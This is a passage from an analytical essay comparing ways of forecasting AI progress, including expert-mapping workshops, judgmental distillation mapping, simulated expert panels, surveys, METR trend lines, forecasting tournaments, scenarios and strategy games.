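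Gruetzemacher accepts that this is a serious problem but thinks it would be extreme to reject the method because of it. Companies could ask their own employees, and a well-funded non-profit could pay people for their time. If there were only one round a year, a gift card or help with the hotel bill might persuade researchers to stay for a workshop after a conference. Early-career forecasters could do most of the analysis, with senior ones as advisers. He also argues that statistics alone are inadequate for unprecedented technologies, so any good forecast will need expert judgment.

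These suggestions address the problem of cost better than the problem of selecting experts. Gruetzemacher recognises that a company that relies on its own staff will get a biased sample, and the 2018 survey shows how much the dates can depend on who answers.

Language models might reduce the human work. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a single model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts discussing Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel settled on 15 factors with three possible states each, such as low, medium and high. It then judged how each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of every other factor, which makes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 judgments. A human group would have about 30 seconds for each judgment in 16 hours, the length of an AGI-SNM workshop.

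Their Monte Carlo simulation also varied the strengths of the links, varying them more where the panel was less confident. Anyone using JDM could do the same, since the links can matter as much as the input dates. The panel's transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a reader can look up the reasons for any judgment.

One model plays all five experts, so they draw on the same training and are likely to share its mistakes. Ross and Ross told them to challenge one another, which may bring out more arguments but does not make them independent. Ross and Ross suggest that several different models could play the experts instead, and that people could step in at any stage. Forecasting AI is also difficult because some of the most relevant evidence is inside companies, and a model may know nothing about it.

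A sensible compromise would be to have a model draft the graph and human experts check the links that change the dates most. In the illustration, the answer to whether C needs both A and B could move the median by three years, so it is worth asking an expert, though many of the other 1,889 questions might not be.

### Testing the forecasts

Gruetzemacher proposed starting with a small trial of JDM and the framework, with some questions that would resolve within one to three years. If the early forecasts did well, organisations would have a reason to pay for a full version. If they were no more accurate than forecasts from existing methods, he wanted to consider whether the process had still helped people plan. He wrote in 2019 that work towards this trial was under way, but it is unclear whether anyone completed it.

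Such a test would also miss the most distinctive part of JDM, the graph. Most questions that resolve within three years would be about first-order technologies, whose forecasts come from Delphi studies, markets or superforecasters. In the illustration, C can't arrive before year 4, so the test would cover only A and B. Good results would show that the inputs were accurate, but not that the graph was right.

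Forecasters could test the links by recording a prediction of how soon technology C will follow once A or B arrives, then comparing it with what happens. Gruetzemacher also suggests trying the method outside AI, where results might come sooner. In a field where new technologies build on one another every few months, researchers could check a whole chain of links within three years.

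## How the method compares with other ways of forecasting AI

Gruetzemacher's mapping methods are slow and need many experts. Most people who forecast AI instead survey a panel, extend a trend, run a tournament or write a story, all of which are quicker. The table compares these approaches with AGI-SNM and JDM.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Can events test it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
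| AGI-SNM | 15–20 experts for about 16 hours | A graph of possible routes | Partly: events can reveal a missing route or a wrong order | Timing and likelihood |
| JDM | Data, forecasts and expert opinions about links | A small graph with probabilistic dates | Yes, but slowly for later technologies | Routes the forecasters leave out |
| Surveys and panels | Many experts' answers | Probabilities and dates | Yes | How one development leads to another |
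| Trend extrapolation | Repeated measurements of one quantity | A curve and a date | Yes, often within months | Whatever the measure leaves out |
| Markets and tournaments | Forecasts on precise questions | A probability for each question | Yes, usually within months | Distant or vague events |
| Stories, scenario sets and games | The judgment of writers or players | Accounts of possible futures | Only where they make dated claims | Futures nobody wrote or played |

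### Surveys and panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results for April and May 2026. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

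The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 80% and 50% medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. An AGI-SNM map contains no such figure, and a JDM team would need many interviews to produce one.

The panel's shorter forecasts are already testable. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, one model reached 3.1 hours in a new measurement. More than seven months of the year remained, which suggests that the experts expected slower progress. Some of the panel's longer forecasts are also specific enough to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the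 median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040.

Like Gruetzemacher, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) object in *Artificial Canaries* to forecasts that consist only of dates. They add that surveys cannot show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. The panel now partly addresses this by collecting its members' reasons and asking what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Those answers could be used to build a map, but someone would still have to work out how the factors affect one another.

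### Trend lines

The 3.4-hour forecast refers to a measurement by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for the 50% measure of about 196 days over the whole period, and 131 days since 2023. A tenfold increase takes about 21 months at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one.

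Anyone can extend this line without an opinion on how AGI will work, and can check it against new models every few months. But METR is running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours on the 50% measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

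The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. This is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group explains that it now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

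A simple version of the new model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The waiting time is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic employees, gives a forecast of 15 months. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, a doubling time of 5 months gives 44 months. So this forecast depends on expert judgment, as JDM does, but it needs fewer judgments, and a reader can change them and see how the forecast changes.

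### Markets and tournaments

In 2019 Gruetzemacher proposed using prediction markets and superforecasting only for the nearest technologies in a judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) graph. Forecasting tournaments still provide evidence mainly about near-term questions, but AI systems now compete in them alongside people.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20 in the second. When that review appeared, Metaculus's leaderboard also showed the professionals ahead of individual AI systems. The quarterly comparisons used live questions, which prevents information about the answers from leaking into the test, as it can when researchers use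 questions that have already resolved.

If AI systems could forecast when the first technologies in a graph will arrive about as well as professionals can, one of JDM's larger costs would fall. A team could update those dates every week instead of once a year. The team would still need a way to judge the links between technologies. Even excellent AI forecasts on questions that resolve within a few months would be little evidence that AI systems can judge what a technology will make possible in ten years.

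Tournaments also depend on someone asking the right questions. A market can give an accurate probability that a household robot will pass a certain test even if nobody asks about the memory system that would make the robot possible. An AGI-SNM workshop could suggest such questions, especially about technologies that lie on several paths to transformative AI.

### Stories and games

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, tells the story, with dates, of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but details give people specific hypotheses to examine. A detailed scenario is unlikely to be right in every respect, because even ten independent claims that each have an 80% chance of being right have only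 about an 11% chance of all being right.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a later self-assessment, estimates that events are moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures used and how they are combined. It rates the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The next section looks more like a miss, because the Chinese government does not seem to have consolidated the country's AI projects as the scenario predicted.

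A workshop could have drawn one branch where China consolidated its AI projects and another where it didn't. One of them would have matched what happened, but the map would have been harder to learn from because the participants wouldn't have said which branch they expected.

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios instead: a plateau in progress, domination by a few large companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off. They used morphological analysis, in which planners choose several variables, list the possible settings of each, combine them and discard the combinations that make no sense. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where they work, they cut 25 candidate variables to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times as fast.

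Nine questions with two possible answers each give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team ruled out pairs and triplets of answers rather than reading all 512. For example, they rejected an escalating US–China AI rivalry without automated AI research, which removed 128 combinations at once. This could exclude plausible futures, since governments might start a race because they expect automated research, even if it never arrives. The team also dropped some plausible combinations that were less useful to policymakers. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them using comments from 20 experts.

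List found that all four scenarios in the 1997 study came true together. Morphological analysis avoids this problem by defining each variable fairly precisely. It starts with combinations of conditions, whereas SNM starts with causes, and the writers work out afterwards how each combination could come about. The team chose not to assign likelihoods, so nobody can score the scenarios as a forecast, but events can still count against individual scenarios. For example, in the plateau scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which has not happened.

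Gruetzemacher has also worked on games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree. A facilitator then reveals and resolves all the choices together.

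The technology tree shows which developments depend on others, which is part of what an AGI-SNM map shows. The game adds people with reasons to pursue one branch rather than another, whom Gruetzemacher and Paradice had left out when they adapted List's workshop. For example, two governments may follow the same technical route but reach very different outcomes because one signs a treaty.

The study's findings come from a structured interview exercise with the game's three senior facilitators, who concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. It is useful for policymakers to practise handling these situations, but the findings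 are weak evidence about the real world because the designers built the game around a race and the facilitators were describing patterns in games they had run themselves.

### Two other causal maps

Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted experts to draw a directed graph, but for the narrower purpose of finding "canaries", early signs that several other advances might soon follow. Each node is a milestone, such as a new ability. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, and the experts can specify that A is necessary for B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that blocks an important later milestone.

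For their demonstration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had named the main limitations of machine learning. They turned the limitations into milestones and drew the arrows themselves, which they admit makes the graph far from definitive. It produced three candidate canaries:

- representations that let a system keep track of which value belongs to which role, as in who gave what to whom
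- flexible memory
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

"Artificial Canaries" asks experts questions that are probably easier to answer than those in an AGI-SNM workshop. It argues that machine-learning researchers know the limits of the methods they use every day, but that asking them directly for milestones towards human-level AI does not draw on their expertise. AGI-SNM also asks for recent milestones, but it then needs whole visions of AGI and routes connecting them to the present. A canary graph can be useful with large parts missing, as long as the experts have identified a few real bottlenecks. Like the workshop map, it has no dates.

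*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a different kind of graph, drawn by a project that included Gruetzemacher. The graph maps the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A node might be a claim about how much computing power human-level AI would need. An arrow means that information about one node should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, evidence that the human brain has a simple design could lower the estimate of the computing power needed, even though the brain's design does not cause progress in AI.

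This makes the graph better for explaining disagreements than for planning research. A funder who reads it as an SNM map might try to bring about something that is only a clue. But the graph can show "and", "or" and "not" explicitly, which removes the ambiguity of the workshop's ribbons.

The project also modelled several routes to high-level machine intelligence, including larger versions of current deep learning, simulated evolution and copying the brain, and used the earliest date estimated for any of them. Its members noticed that this biases the forecast towards early dates. Suppose three routes would each take ten years, and a forecaster's estimate for each is equally likely to be 6, 10 or 14 years. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be 6 in 19 cases out of 27, so the model will usually predict AI four years too early. When a technology needs three things and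 the model uses the latest date, the forecast is biased towards late dates instead. JDM would have the same problem, and adding more routes to the map would make it worse.

### Did AGI need a map of its parts?

Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted a graph with vague nodes because, in 2019, nobody could fully describe the parts of an AGI system. One objection is that nobody needed such a description. Much of the progress since then has come from making language models larger, training them on more data and extending them with further training and tools. A simple trend line matched a good deal of this progress without describing the parts.

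An AGI-SNM group in 2019 could have written "much larger language models" on a note. But the holonic principle would have encouraged the group to divide intelligence into abilities such as planning, memory and language, and to look for a route to each. The group would have found it hard to draw a map in which a single technology improved at most of these abilities as it was made larger.

The graph by Cremer and Whittlestone has a similar weakness. They suggested that grammar and mathematical reasoning depended on representations that keep track of roles and values. Language models now write fluently and solve difficult mathematical problems. They may have learned such representations during training, so the graph's arrows could still be right. But a forecaster who waited for researchers to announce a breakthrough in such representations before expecting progress in mathematics could have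 waited too long.

Trend lines have also been wrong, mostly by underestimating progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. The employee's own forecasts from only a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". A planner who relied on the trend would have correctly expected progress but left too little time to prepare for it.

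Defenders of mapping can point out that a trend line doesn't show why its slope changes. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that the annual improvement rose from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Whether or not that is correct, it is a causal argument about why progress sped up and what might slow it again. A forecaster needs some such argument to decide whether to extrapolate the faster rate or the slower one.

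The AI Futures Project has run into the same limitation. It acknowledged that a well-measured trend can lack a meaningful endpoint when it switched from task length to coding speed-up. Its forecasters also adjust the model's output for things the curve may miss. One expects a shortage of suitable training data to delay progress a little. Another thinks poor reasoning or alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) might become the bottleneck for automated coding. The second forecaster lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown problems like these.

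These doubts would fit easily on a small map. If better alignment is necessary for automated coding, it needs its own node and forecast, because faster progress in writing code won't make up for a lack of it. This is a good reason to put a few possible bottlenecks beside a trend line, but it does much less to justify asking 20 people to map every component of an artificial mind.

The method also assumes that experts can recognise bottlenecks in advance. Flexible memory is a useful test because Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to unlock continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience. People still disagree about how much AI needs continual learning. If it arrives and several other abilities quickly follow, their graph will have shown a bottleneck that METR's curve could not. If AI can do nearly all human work without it, the experts will have been wrong to consider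 it a bottleneck.
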